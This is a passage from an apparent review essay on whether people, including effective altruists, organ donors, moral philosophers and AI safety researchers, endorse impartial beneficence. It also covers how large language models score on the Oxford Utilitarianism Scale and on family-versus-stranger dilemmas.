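Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, warns that when instructions openly mention intuition or reason, participants may answer as they think an intuitive or rational person would. Many people associate cold logic with killing one to save five, but few have a similar stereotype about donating a kidney, so this effect alone could produce the pattern in the table, even if nobody thought harder than usual. Capraro and his co-authors note that hurrying or distracting people has similar effects on sacrificial dilemmas, but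 in 2019 they had no earlier results on impartial beneficence to compare with their own.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

People can also reflect by imagining themselves in a different position. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which place in that society they would occupy. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied this idea to particular decisions in seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants.

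In the footbridge case, for example, there is one man on the bridge and five people on the track. If you are equally likely to be any of the six, you have a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes the man and a one in six chance if nobody does, so even an egoist would want the push. Participants first reasoned behind the veil of ignorance and then responded to a more conventional version of the same dilemma.

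Participants who had first reasoned in this way made more utilitarian choices about a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy for self-driving cars. They also more often chose the more effective of two charities when real money was at stake. According to Huang and colleagues, anchoring (sticking close to one's first answer), reasoning about probabilities and general perspective-taking can't explain the results.

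The charity decision comes closest to impartial beneficence. But participants were choosing where a donation should go, so the experiment shows a change in their choice of charity. It doesn't show whether they would give more of their own money or think they had to. The philosophical dilemma and the self-driving car case involve harming some people to save more, which Capraro's participants also accepted more readily when they relied on reason.

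Better evidence for the reply comes from Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), who applied the veil to a dilemma from the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked 414 people, then 1,276 more in a replication, whether hospitals short of ventilators should favour younger patients. Older participants tended to oppose this, but came to support it after considering which policy they would prefer if they didn't know whether they were young or old. The veil seems to have removed the extra weight they gave to their own interests. But the participants were judging a hospital policy, not deciding how much of their own savings to give away, and people tend to want impartiality from public institutions anyway.

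The veil is a less reliable guide to what we owe our families. If the woman with 1,000 dollars didn't know whether she was the brother or the stranger, she would want the stranger to get the money, because she would rather have an even chance of 30 units than of 10. But she could instead use the veil to choose a general rule. Whoever she turns out to be, she will probably have relatives, and she may prefer a world where brothers and sisters can rely on each other, even if it contains slightly less well-being. Rawls used the veil to argue against utilitarianism, but Greene, Huang and Bazerman think the experiments in their paper *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* support consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

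### Arguments for giving

Participants in the experiments so far had to do their own thinking. In other experiments, participants read an argument for helping poor people far away and then decided how much of a possible bonus to donate.

Schwitzgebel and McVey (2018) ran an experiment with 918 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Some participants read a version of Singer's argument for a duty to help the distant poor, some read a true story about a family whom a donation had rescued from slavery, some read both, and some read a passage from a physics textbook. Each participant had a one in ten chance of winning 10 dollars and decided in advance how much of it to give away.

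Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, had reason to expect a similar argument to fail, because earlier research suggested that people help others mostly on impulse and that reflection often makes them less helpful. They analysed the answers of 975 Americans, recruited to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some participants read that almost everyone would save a child drowning in a shallow pond, that most people think all lives have equal worth, and that we neglect distant children because we evolved in small groups that distrusted outsiders. This text included a version of the premise about unexamined intuitions. Others saw a picture of a single child whom a charity had helped, and the control group read no appeal. Participants could win 100 dollars.

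| Experiment | Possible bonus | Control group gave | Readers of the argument gave | People who got the story or picture gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and McVey | $10 | $3.97 | $4.17 | $4.70 |
| Lindauer and colleagues | $100 | $35.66 | $41.83 | $45.51 |

In the earlier experiment, the story raised both donations and moral opinions about giving, while the argument had no detectable effect on either. Readers of the argument gave an estimated 20 cents more than the control group, but the uncertainty ranged from 56 cents less to 97 cents more. In the later experiment, they gave about 6 dollars more than the control group, an effect size of about 0.19. The main test of this difference was significant only because it was one-sided, in the direction the researchers had predicted. Combining the argument and the picture did not clearly raise more than either did alone.

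In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) found in four experiments that narratives consistently raised donations, but only some arguments did. The effective texts raised donations by about a dollar out of ten, apparently because they engaged readers' emotions, imagination and interest.

Schwitzgebel wondered whether his arguments were not good enough. In 2020 he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for a philosophical argument that would persuade people to donate. Contestants couldn't tell stories, mention real people or use vivid descriptions. According to *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), they received 90 entries and picked 20 to test. Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won with an argument about trachoma, an infection that causes blindness. They wrote that 25 dollars can save a child in a poor country from going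 blind, and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight.

A study with 2,161 participants then compared the five most promising entries with a control text. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports that people who read one of the five gave about a dollar more out of ten and had more positive attitudes to donating. The null result from the earlier experiment with one argument therefore doesn't hold for arguments in general. A dollar is a considerable increase, but participants had only a one in ten chance of receiving the bonus they gave from, so promising a dollar cost them 10 cents on average.

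In a second study, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. Those that mentioned children, described the specific effects of a donation or stressed that a large benefit costs very little raised more money. Mentioning the equivalence of persons, the idea closest to impartial beneficence, predicted donations less well. In a preliminary analysis, appeals to equality raised the most, 60 cents more than other arguments, but only four of the 90 entries made one. The eight entries that used the veil of ignorance or similar thought experiments did no better than the rest.

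This makes sense if the arguments mainly persuade people that a small donation does a lot of good. In the winning entry, Lindauer and Singer reasoned that most of us would pay 25,000 dollars or more to save our own child from blindness, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much. We should therefore give 25 dollars to save a poor child's sight. A mother who gives her own daughter 900 times the weight of a child abroad can accept this argument and donate. Her donation is generous and may do a great deal of good, but she is about as far from impartial beneficence as before.

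Measures of belief show the same pattern. Lindauer and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that they had a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty. The average was 3.34 among people who had read the argument and 3.28 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all these experiments participants chose between keeping money and giving it to charity, so we can't tell whether they became more willing to help a stranger instead of a relative. They also decided almost immediately after reading. Lindauer and colleagues hope that arguments change people's thinking for longer than pictures do, but they leave this to future research.

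They also cite effective altruism as a sign that arguments can persuade people to give, and Schwitzgebel believes Singer's arguments have influenced his own donations. Some readers clearly do change, but to find out how common this is, we also need to count those who read the same essays and carried on as before. The best place to find them is a classroom where everybody has to do the reading.

### Ethics classes

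In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an essay in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life. The other read an essay by James Rachels against eating meat. Each student was then supposed to attend a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant, who presented considerations on both sides. About a week later, the researchers e-mailed everyone an anonymous questionnaire and received 1,032 usable responses.

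In an earlier summary of the results, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2019) reported that 43 percent of the meat group thought it unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 percent of the giving group. The two groups didn't differ on whether charitable giving is a duty, though the giving group had read and discussed Singer and the meat group had spent the week on vegetarianism.

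The same kind of teaching changed students' opinions on eating meat but not on charitable giving, so boredom or a useless questionnaire can't explain the result. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Singer's argument, though, since the researchers chose meat partly because they expected students' opinions on it to be unstable, and vegetarians led all the discussions about it. The study also didn't track donations, so some students may have given more without changing their answers.

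In one study, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among students who studied meat ethics and stayed the same in the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a return to old habits in the two months of data. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* later extended the work to another 730 students. An hour of philosophy can therefore change behaviour for weeks, at least when the change is as small as ordering a different lunch.

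Schwitzgebel's 2013 review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, reanalysed data from the universities of Zurich and Washington, where students could give small fixed sums to selected charities when they registered for classes. Philosophy students gave more often than others, but not detectably more often as their studies went on. This suggests that philosophy attracts generous people, with no sign that it makes them more generous. However, students weren't randomly assigned to their subjects, and those who took Singer seriously might have kept their money for more effective charities than the ones on the form.

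### What would count as reflective endorsement

If an experiment did raise agreement with impartial beneficence, the result would support the reply only if participants endorsed the view on reflection. Agreeing with it after reading a persuasive text would not be enough. They would have to understand what it requires, for example that the woman with 1,000 dollars must be ready to let her brother struggle with his rent.

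She should also have heard the best case for the other side. The contest entrants wrote only in favour of giving. A fairer test would show other participants an equally good essay defending loyalty to one's family. If each essay moved its readers towards its own conclusion, we would know that people can be swayed in either direction, but not where they would end up after weighing both.

Finally, someone whom reflection has made more impartial should keep her opinion when her circumstances change. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* reports a test of this. Participants chose a principle for an AI system that helped members of a group, either giving priority to the worst off or maximising the total. Some chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in the group. The researchers then reassigned the positions, so that some people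 who had benefited from their principle would now lose out under it, and let everyone choose again. In three studies, the odds that these people stuck to their principle were 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3 times as high if they had first chosen behind the veil as if they had known their position. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.3 to 34, and a fourth study found no difference.

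The researchers call it reflective endorsement when people keep their chosen principle for another round of a game. This is a better test than asking once, but a person who sticks to a principle in a game may still drop it when her brother needs help with the rent. The test also measures commitment to whichever principle someone chose, including the one that favours the worst off over the greatest total benefit.

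Short experiments leave too little time for reflection and argument to make people more impartial. Participants spend a few minutes on one case, usually with money they don't yet have, and may want to please the researcher. If the average rises by a fifth of a point, everyone could have shifted slightly or a few people could have changed their views a lot, and only the second would much increase the number of strong impartialists. A better study would randomly assign people to a long course that covered both sides, then ask them a year later what they thought they owed to strangers and check what they had given.

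Even long reflection might not lead people to agree about impartial beneficence. Sidgwick and Nagel both started from the idea that everyone is equally important, but they disagreed about what it requires of us. A defender of impartial beneficence could reply that Nagel hasn't reflected enough. But if reflection counts as sufficient only when it ends in agreement, the claim that everyone would accept impartial beneficence on reflection is true by definition, and no fact about the public could count for or against it.

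## Effective altruists, moral philosophers and AI safety researchers

Students who read and discussed Singer for a week were no more likely than their classmates to call giving a duty, but some people have thought about his arguments for years. Effective altruists plan their donations around such arguments, and moral philosophers debate them professionally. If impartial beneficence is common anywhere in the West, it should be common in these groups. People choose to join them, though, so if a group's views differ from the public's, the ideas may have changed its members, or people who already thought this way may have joined.

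### People who pledge a tenth of their income

Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least 10 percent of their lifetime income to effective charities. The psychologists Matti Wilks, Jessica McCurdy and Paul Bloom compared people who had taken this pledge with a control group from the same countries. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian 2024) reports 536 participants from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, but its counts of 294 pledgers and 240 controls add up to 534.

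Pledgers scored higher than controls on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, according to an early abstract of the study on the *Other data* page of EA Market Testing, a project on how to promote effective giving. Pledgers also extended moral concern to more kinds of beings, were more willing to revise their beliefs, and were better at recognising fear in photographs of faces. They were not clearly more empathetic or compassionate. The groups were large enough to give the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so a reliable difference could still be small.

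Wilks and her co-authors expected pledgers to care more than others about finding the best possible option in general, but pledgers scored lower on that trait. People can apparently want their donations to do the most good without being perfectionists about everything else. The study did not measure income or social class, so some of the differences between pledgers and others may reflect who can afford the pledge.

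### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares 176 ordinary adults with 119 people who called themselves effective altruists and 65 people who had given an organ, nearly always a kidney, to a stranger while alive. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers the same participants and concentrates on what people give and how they think.

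The table shows how much each group of altruists differed from the controls, in standard deviations. A negative number means the altruists scored lower.

| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice for strangers (questionnaire) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Preference for helping where it does most good (questionnaire) | 1.06 | −0.43 |
| Approval of helping distant people instead of closer ones | 0.65 | 0.71 |
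| Choosing money for others over money for oneself | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Choosing life-saving charities over less effective ones | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Share of income donated | 1.01 | 0.58 |

If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of 0.94 standard deviations means that the average effective altruist was more willing to sacrifice for strangers than about 83 percent of the controls, and that a randomly chosen control would outscore a randomly chosen effective altruist about one time in four. The gap is much larger than the effect of reading an argument for charity, which raised donations by about 0.19 standard deviations in the experiment by Lindauer and his co-authors.

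Effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6 percent of their income each year, compared with 10.5 percent for organ donors and 3.7 percent for controls. The standard deviation among effective altruists was 18 percentage points, larger than their average. Because donations can't be negative, a few very generous people must have raised the average, and the typical effective altruist probably gave less than 15.6 percent.

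The answers about volunteering are harder to believe. Effective altruists said they spent 24 percent of their time on it, and controls said 9 percent. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that would be 27 and 10 hours a week. Respondents may have counted paid work for charities, or thought only of their free time. Their reports of what they donate may be similarly imprecise, though the choices in the other tasks are consistent with those reports.

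On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, effective altruists and organ donors both endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly than controls did, and effective altruists scored highest. Law and colleagues' main text gives the size of the gap only for instrumental harm, on which effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above controls and 1.18 above organ donors. The researchers found this striking because the leading texts of effective altruism reject instrumental harm. They suggest that some effective altruists may have been signalling that they judge acts by their outcomes, without intending to harm anyone.

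Kahane and colleagues' surveys of lay Americans give a rough idea of what these gaps mean in points. In one sample, instrumental harm averaged 3.31 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.22, so a person 0.96 standard deviations above average would score about 4.5, between neutral and mild agreement. Impartial beneficence averaged 3.65 in the same sample, with a standard deviation of 1.20, and 16 percent of people scored 5 or higher. If effective altruists were 0.94 standard deviations above that average, as they were for willingness to sacrifice, they would average about 4.8, and a little over 40 percent of them would score at least 5. This is a guess, because the two questionnaires differ and Law's controls may not resemble Kahane's sample. But it shows that a group can average far above the public on this scale while many of its members don't agree firmly with impartial beneficence.

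People who donate a kidney to a stranger accept impartial beneficence without the rest of utilitarianism. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 such donors with 58 similar adults. The donors agreed more with the items on impartial beneficence but not with those on instrumental harm. Amormino and colleagues also note that in laboratory tasks, donors' generosity falls only slightly as the recipient becomes more distant. Even so, a donor may think she was free to keep her kidney, in which case she admires impartial beneficence but is not a strong impartialist.

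Effective altruists and donors were both more impartial than the public, but only effective altruists were unusually good at reasoning. On word problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, they did better than controls by 0.52 standard deviations, while donors did worse by 0.40. People may become impartial by thinking harder, but unusual skill at reasoning can't be necessary. Donors reported more empathic concern than controls, by 0.45 standard deviations, while effective altruists were no different. Among effective altruists, Law and colleagues found that better reasoners approved more of helping distant people at the expense of closer ones but reported giving a smaller share of their income, about 5.6 percentage points less for each standard deviation of reasoning ability, with empathy held constant.

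### Loyalty to family

Effective altruists attached less moral importance to family loyalty, and expressed less moral concern for friends and family, than either controls or organ donors did. Both effective altruists and organ donors expressed more concern than controls for every other kind of person, including members of disliked groups and villains. Organ donors were more even-handed than controls because they cared more about distant people, while effective altruists also cared somewhat less about close ones.

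In studies by Earp and colleagues, ordinary Americans who endorsed impartial beneficence still cared a lot about close people, and were more motivated to form close, caring relationships. Effective altruists' lower concern for family may therefore be due to something particular to them, whether the movement's ideas or the people it attracts.

Law and his co-authors also tested whether family loyalty predicted altruism within each group, holding six other values constant. Among effective altruists, those who valued family loyalty more were less willing to sacrifice for strangers, less interested in effectiveness, and less likely to choose life-saving charities or give up money for others. Among controls, family loyalty predicted only lower approval of people who help strangers at the expense of those close to them. Among organ donors, it did not clearly predict any of the measures. Volunteering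 came closest, with an estimate of −0.37 and a plausible range of −0.80 to 0.07. The paper's abstract describes family loyalty as a negative predictor across all the groups, but the evidence is much stronger for effective altruists than for the other two.

People who valued loyalty to their group more were, by contrast, more willing to sacrifice for strangers in all three samples, and organ donors valued it more than controls did. Law and his co-authors suggest that some altruists may think of humanity, or of everyone in need, as their group. They tested whether group loyalty mattered more for people with wider moral circles, but the result was too uncertain to support the idea. If they are right, loyalty to a large group may be compatible with helping strangers in a way that loyalty to relatives is not, because a stranger can belong to the group but not to the family.

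These correlations can't show why effective altruists value family loyalty less. Members may have absorbed the movement's ideas, or people with weaker family ties may be more likely to join. Parents of young children may answer such questions differently from people without children, but the researchers' sample descriptions don't include parental status.

### Who was in the samples

| | Effective altruists (119) | Organ donors (65) | Controls (176) |
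|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66% | 34% | 55% |
| White | 61% | 91% | 66% |
| Average age | 32 | 53 | 37 |
| Living in the United States | 39% | 94% | 59% |
| Average education | Bachelor's degree | Bachelor's degree | Associate's degree (two years of college) |

Law and his co-authors chose controls who resembled the altruists in nationality, gender and age, and for the donors also in race, but they did not match education. On an 11-step scale, effective altruists were one step above controls, about half a standard deviation. Education could account for some of the gap, since Western college graduates divide money a little more evenly than other people do. The differences in giving remained when the researchers held income constant.

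A quarter of the effective altruists in the study lived in Africa, Asia or South America. The study therefore doesn't strictly compare a Western movement with Western publics, though the controls had a similar mix of nationalities.

The researchers recruited effective altruists through the Effective Altruism Forum, a Giving What We Can chat group and Peter Singer's Twitter account, and paid each 15 dollars. People who follow these channels are probably more committed than those who once attended a meeting, so the sample may overstate how impartial effective altruists are. But paid surveys on social media also attract people who want the money. Of the 206 people who completed the survey, the researchers removed 87 for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent. Any impostors who passed these checks would have made effective altruists look more like the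 public than they are.

Matching also can't remove self-selection. A man of the same age, income and country as an effective altruist may have read Singer at university and not been persuaded. To learn how much the movement changes its members' views, researchers would have to measure people's views before they joined and follow them for several years.

### Impartial within a budget

Effective altruists often reply that their movement doesn't ask for impartial beneficence in the demanding sense. In "The Definition of Effective Altruism", the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, describes it as a project of finding out how to do the most good with given resources and then acting on the answer. Under this definition, people should be impartial with whatever they set aside for doing good, but it doesn't specify how much that should be. *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual*,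 a post by a defender of the movement, similarly argues that a person can adopt the project without making it her only one, and it doesn't criticize people who do good through commitments to particular communities or individuals.

On this view, if the woman with 1,000 dollars has already put the money in her charity fund, she should send it to the stranger and not to her brother. If the money is in her household account, she may pay her brother's rent even if the stranger would gain 300 units of well-being instead of 30, because she sets her own charity budget and can give her brother any weight she likes outside it. Limited impartialism is therefore compatible with special obligations and with nearly everything that the public believes about family. Someone who holds only this view doesn't accept impartial beneficence as a requirement.

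Answers to the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale can show whether effective altruists hold only this limited view. *Measuring Impartial Beneficence* lists the items, which concern people's lives as a whole rather than a budget. Three of them are that people should care equally about the well-being of everyone on the planet and not favour those physically or emotionally close to them, that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if it could greatly benefit others, and that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose own have failed. A consistent defender of limited impartiality should disagree with all three. If effective altruists generally held only the limited view, we would expect them to score about as low as the public, but they scored highest of the three groups.

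This is reasonable evidence that many members believe more than the definition requires, but weaker evidence that they reject favouring their families, since only one of the five items is about that. Someone who chose the lowest answer on that item and the highest on the other four would average 5.8, well above most of the public. Publishing the answers to each item separately could settle this. The members' lower concern for friends and family also fits badly with the limited view, because giving a tenth of one's income to strangers is no reason to value one's sister less. But that finding concerns averages, and some members may fit MacAskill's description exactly.

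Effective altruists' giving looks more like limited impartiality. Suppose a member earns 62,500 dollars, the middle of the average income bracket in Law's sample, and gives 15.6 percent of it to people who live on 1,000 dollars a year. She keeps 52,750 dollars. If well-being grows with the logarithm of income, as in the earlier calculations, one more dollar would do about 53 times as much good for the recipients as for her. If she stops giving there because she thinks she has done what she should, she counts a stranger's well-being at about one fifty-third of her own. For a control who gives 3.7 percent of the same income, assuming his gifts reach equally poor people, the weight is about one sixtieth.

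By this standard, effective altruists are very generous and barely closer to strict impartiality than anyone else. The calculation ignores taxes, children and the cost of living in an expensive city. It also treats giving as a measure of belief, though a member might think she ought to give half her income and fail to do it. Law and his co-authors found that agreement with impartial beneficence did not predict how much of their income effective altruists gave away, or how often they chose the more effective charity when a real dollar was at stake. Members seem to give about the same whether or not they endorse the demanding view, as we would expect if a common norm such as the 10 percent pledge influences their giving more than private conviction does.

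### Moral philosophers

Kahane and colleagues also gave their scale to 81 people who specialise in moral philosophy. A little over half were graduate students, 17 percent were postdoctoral researchers, 14 percent were lecturers or associate professors, and 6 percent were full professors. They had spent about eight years in the field on average, and 23 were women. They completed the scale, named the ethical theory that best matched their own view, and rated from 1 to 10 how close their view was to classical utilitarianism.

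Among these philosophers, agreement with impartial beneficence and agreement with instrumental harm correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.14 in the lay sample. The two attitudes therefore shared about 56 percent of their variation among philosophers and 2 percent among lay people. A philosopher who thinks that we should donate our spare kidneys would probably also sacrifice one innocent person to save several, but we can infer almost nothing about whether a lay person who thinks so would do the same.

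The most likely reason is that philosophers answer from a theory. A utilitarian knows that her theory supports both donating a kidney and killing one person to save others, and a Kantian knows that his forbids the killing. Lay people have no theory that connects the questions, so they can admire self-sacrifice and still be horrified by the killing. Effective altruists seem to resemble philosophers here, since they scored higher than the public on both parts of the scale, while organ donors scored higher on only one.

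Kahane and his co-authors may have raised the correlation by the way they recruited the philosophers. They wrote to the mailing lists of research centres, deliberately including some that leaned towards utilitarianism, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and others that opposed it, such as the conservative Anscombe Bioethics Centre. People at the extremes agree or disagree with nearly everything on the scale, so a sample with many of them will show a stronger correlation than one with more people in the middle. This recruitment suited the researchers' aim of checking that the scale could distinguish utilitarians from their opponents, but it makes the sample a poor guide to how many philosophers hold each view.

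Philosophers with opposing theories scored very differently on impartial beneficence. The 19 who called themselves utilitarians of some kind scored about 1.4 standard deviations higher than the other 58 who named a theory. The 36 consequentialists, who include the utilitarians, scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the 22 deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong whatever their results. How far moral philosophers are from the public therefore depends on their theory.

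Consequentialists made up 44 percent of the 81. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a much larger poll of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about three in ten accepted consequentialism or leaned towards it, and deontology and virtue ethics each had at least as much support. We would expect roughly this difference from a sample recruited partly through effective altruist organisations.

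Neither figure measures how many philosophers accept impartial beneficence. Some consequentialists think that other things matter besides well-being, and a deontologist can believe in a demanding duty to help strangers as long as she harms nobody. But even if every consequentialist accepted impartial beneficence and nobody else did, it would be a minority view among the people who know the arguments for it best. Defenders who expect most people to accept it after enough reflection have to explain why so many philosophers don't. In Kahane's sample, impartial beneficence scores had no detectable relationship with years spent in philosophy (the correlation was 0.08), so philosophers seem to choose their view early and keep it. But the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, and it compares different people at different stages, not the same people over time.

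### AI safety researchers

Effective altruists have encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some researchers in the field belong to the movement. But the studies of effective altruists, pledgers, organ donors and philosophers don't show whether the two groups share a morality, because none of them sampled AI safety researchers as a group. Law reports his participants' gender, race, region, age, income and education but not their work. Kahane's sample comes closest, since it drew on the mailing list of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI until it closed in 2024. The results don't separate people on that list from people on the others, though, and a philosopher at the institute may have worked on something other than AI.

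Working on AI safety also requires much less impartiality than sending money abroad. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to prevent it even if she cares only about herself and her children. Like the French voter who supports a worldwide limit on carbon emissions, she can benefit strangers and her own family by the same act. Her choice of career reveals little about whose well-being she puts first, because an impartialist might choose the same work to protect billions of people, and someone else might choose it because they like the technical problems.

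The average views of AI safety researchers would depend heavily on how many of them are effective altruists. Suppose the effective altruists among them are 0.94 standard deviations above the public in willingness to sacrifice for strangers, as Law's sample was, and the others match the public. If one researcher in five were an effective altruist, the average researcher would be 0.19 standard deviations above the public. If four in five were, the figure would be 0.75. These shares are invented, and the other researchers may differ from the public too, since many have technical degrees and work in a few wealthy cities.

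AI safety researchers would therefore have to answer questions about what they owe to strangers, since counting the effective altruists in the field would not be enough. Ideally, these would be the same questions that the public has answered, such as how to divide money between a cousin and a stranger or whether a grandmother should pay for mosquito nets instead of her grandson's car. The most informative control group would be software engineers and scientists of the same age and education who work on something else. Without that comparison, a gap between the researchers and the public might only show that young graduates in technical jobs differ from the general population.

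## How language models score beside the public

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing. Developers then train them further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Because most people favour their own relatives, a model trained on their writing might do the same. It might also be more impartial, since that writing includes Singer's essays and the model has no relatives of its own.

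Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaires they give people, because it can also rate a statement from 1 to 7. The rating alone doesn't show whether the model has anything like a moral belief.

### Fifteen models on the Oxford scale

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the nine items of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 15 models. Small changes in the instructions can alter a model's answers, so they wrote six versions. Some listed the options in words and others in numbers, and in half of the numbered versions 7 meant strong disagreement. A model that tends to pick high numbers would therefore average about 4 across the numbered versions and not look like an impartialist. Each model answered every item ten times under each version, giving 300 answers per model on impartial beneficence. Marraffini and colleagues compared these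 answers with the average of 3.65 from one of Kahane's lay samples.

The study's main finding is that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm, but the averages for impartial beneficence are less uniform than this suggests. The table compares two models from each of the six developers that had at least two with usable scores.

| Developer | Smaller or earlier model | Larger or later model |
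|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT (2023): 4.78 | GPT-4: 3.64 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 4.43 | Claude 3 Opus: 3.13 |
| Google | Gemini Pro 1.0: 5.82 | Gemini Pro 1.5: 3.15 |
| Meta | Llama 3 8B: 5.49 | Llama 3 70B: 4.01 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B: 5.58 | Mixtral 8x7B: 4.21 |
| 01.AI | Yi 6B: 5.37 | Yi 34B: 4.63 |

In every pair, the larger or later model was closer to the public. Of the 14 models with usable scores, ten scored clearly above the public, two were about level with it, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored below it. Only six models averaged above 5, the score for slight agreement. The highest score, 6.14, came from Gemma, a small Google model not shown in the table. If the public's scores follow a bell curve, about 98 percent of people would score lower than Gemma, and about two thirds would score higher than Claude 3 Opus.

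The results for instrumental harm fit the headline better. Nine of the 11 models with usable scores scored below the public's 3.31, and Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 1.53. Mistral 7B scored about the same as the public, and Yi 6B accepted instrumental harm more than the public did. Most models therefore didn't answer like utilitarian philosophers, who tend to accept both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. Models that scored high on the first and low on the second look more like the people who gave a kidney to a stranger.

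The statistical tests make these differences look more certain than they are, because 300 answers from one model to five questions are not equivalent to answers from 300 people. To check whether the results depended on the original wording, the researchers had GPT-4 draft 110 new statements and kept 90 after three experts in utilitarianism reviewed them. Nine models rated the new statements, and their average scores for impartial beneficence changed by at most 0.63 points. But neither of the two models that scored below the public was among the nine. No human sample has rated the new statements either, so we don't know how people would typically score on them.

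Some of the new statements are also less demanding than the original ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which reuses the set, quotes one in which it is "morally praiseworthy" to give away much of one's income at some cost to the family's comfort. Many people who think such a gift is optional would agree. Another statement is that aid should be allocated with equal concern for distant strangers and neighbours, with no mention of relatives.

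A second model converted each answer into a number, recording refusals to give an opinion as 0. If a model often refused, any zeros left in its average would understate how impartial its other answers were.

### Newer models, alone and in groups

These 15 models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the benchmark is best read as a record of older models. More recent papers have mostly used the Oxford items for other purposes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* uses the 90 new statements to measure how similarly two models answer, which doesn't require a human average. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) gives six of the original items to models conditioned to take particular moral positions, so the answers mostly show how well the conditioning worked.

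Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used the whole scale to study how discussion affects models' moral judgments. They tested GPT-4.1 and five open models, including Llama 3.3 and QwQ. Each model first rated statements and dilemmas alone. Copies of the same model then discussed them in groups of two or three for six rounds, and each copy gave a final private rating. After discussion, all six models rated directly harming one person to benefit several as more acceptable, although GPT-4.1's ratings changed clearly only in groups of three.

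It is much less clear whether discussion made the models more impartial. The paper's text reports that groups agreed more with impartial beneficence than single models did, but its table of results for each model shows a negative estimated change for five of the six, and a clearly negative one for GPT-4.1, QwQ and Llama 3.3. The signs may be reversed, since elsewhere the paper describes some negative estimates as increases. But the same three models have clearly positive estimates for instrumental harm, so reversing the signs would mean that discussion made them less willing to accept harm. On either reading, these models agreed more with one half of the scale and less with the other after discussion. The study is therefore poor evidence that groups of models become more impartial.

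### Relatives, strangers and money

A more direct test is to change who needs help and see whether the answer changes. Sauter and Schirmer did this with 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), using dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. In the altered version, the hostages are "your family". A strict impartialist would give the same answer to both.

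Nearly all the models were more likely to break the rule in the altered versions. Sauter and Schirmer also wrote versions that described the victims' suffering vividly or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Across all three kinds of change, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who were 12.2 points more likely to break the rule for relatives, 10.5 points when they read about the suffering, and 8.3 points when they read about the benefits. Spelling out the benefits produced the largest shift in most models.

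Models therefore reproduce some of the public's partiality, though it influences them less than consequences do. The human figure of 12.2 points is well within the models' range, so the study doesn't show that people are much more partial than models overall. Models also didn't necessarily favour relatives in the same dilemmas as people. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human majority on 65 percent of the original dilemmas, but its shifts towards relatives had a correlation of only 0.28 with people's shifts. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

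*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examines whether a witness should report a crime when the culprit is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always said reporting was right, and the relationship made little difference. They predicted that people would report friends and family much less often. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their judgments of what is right.

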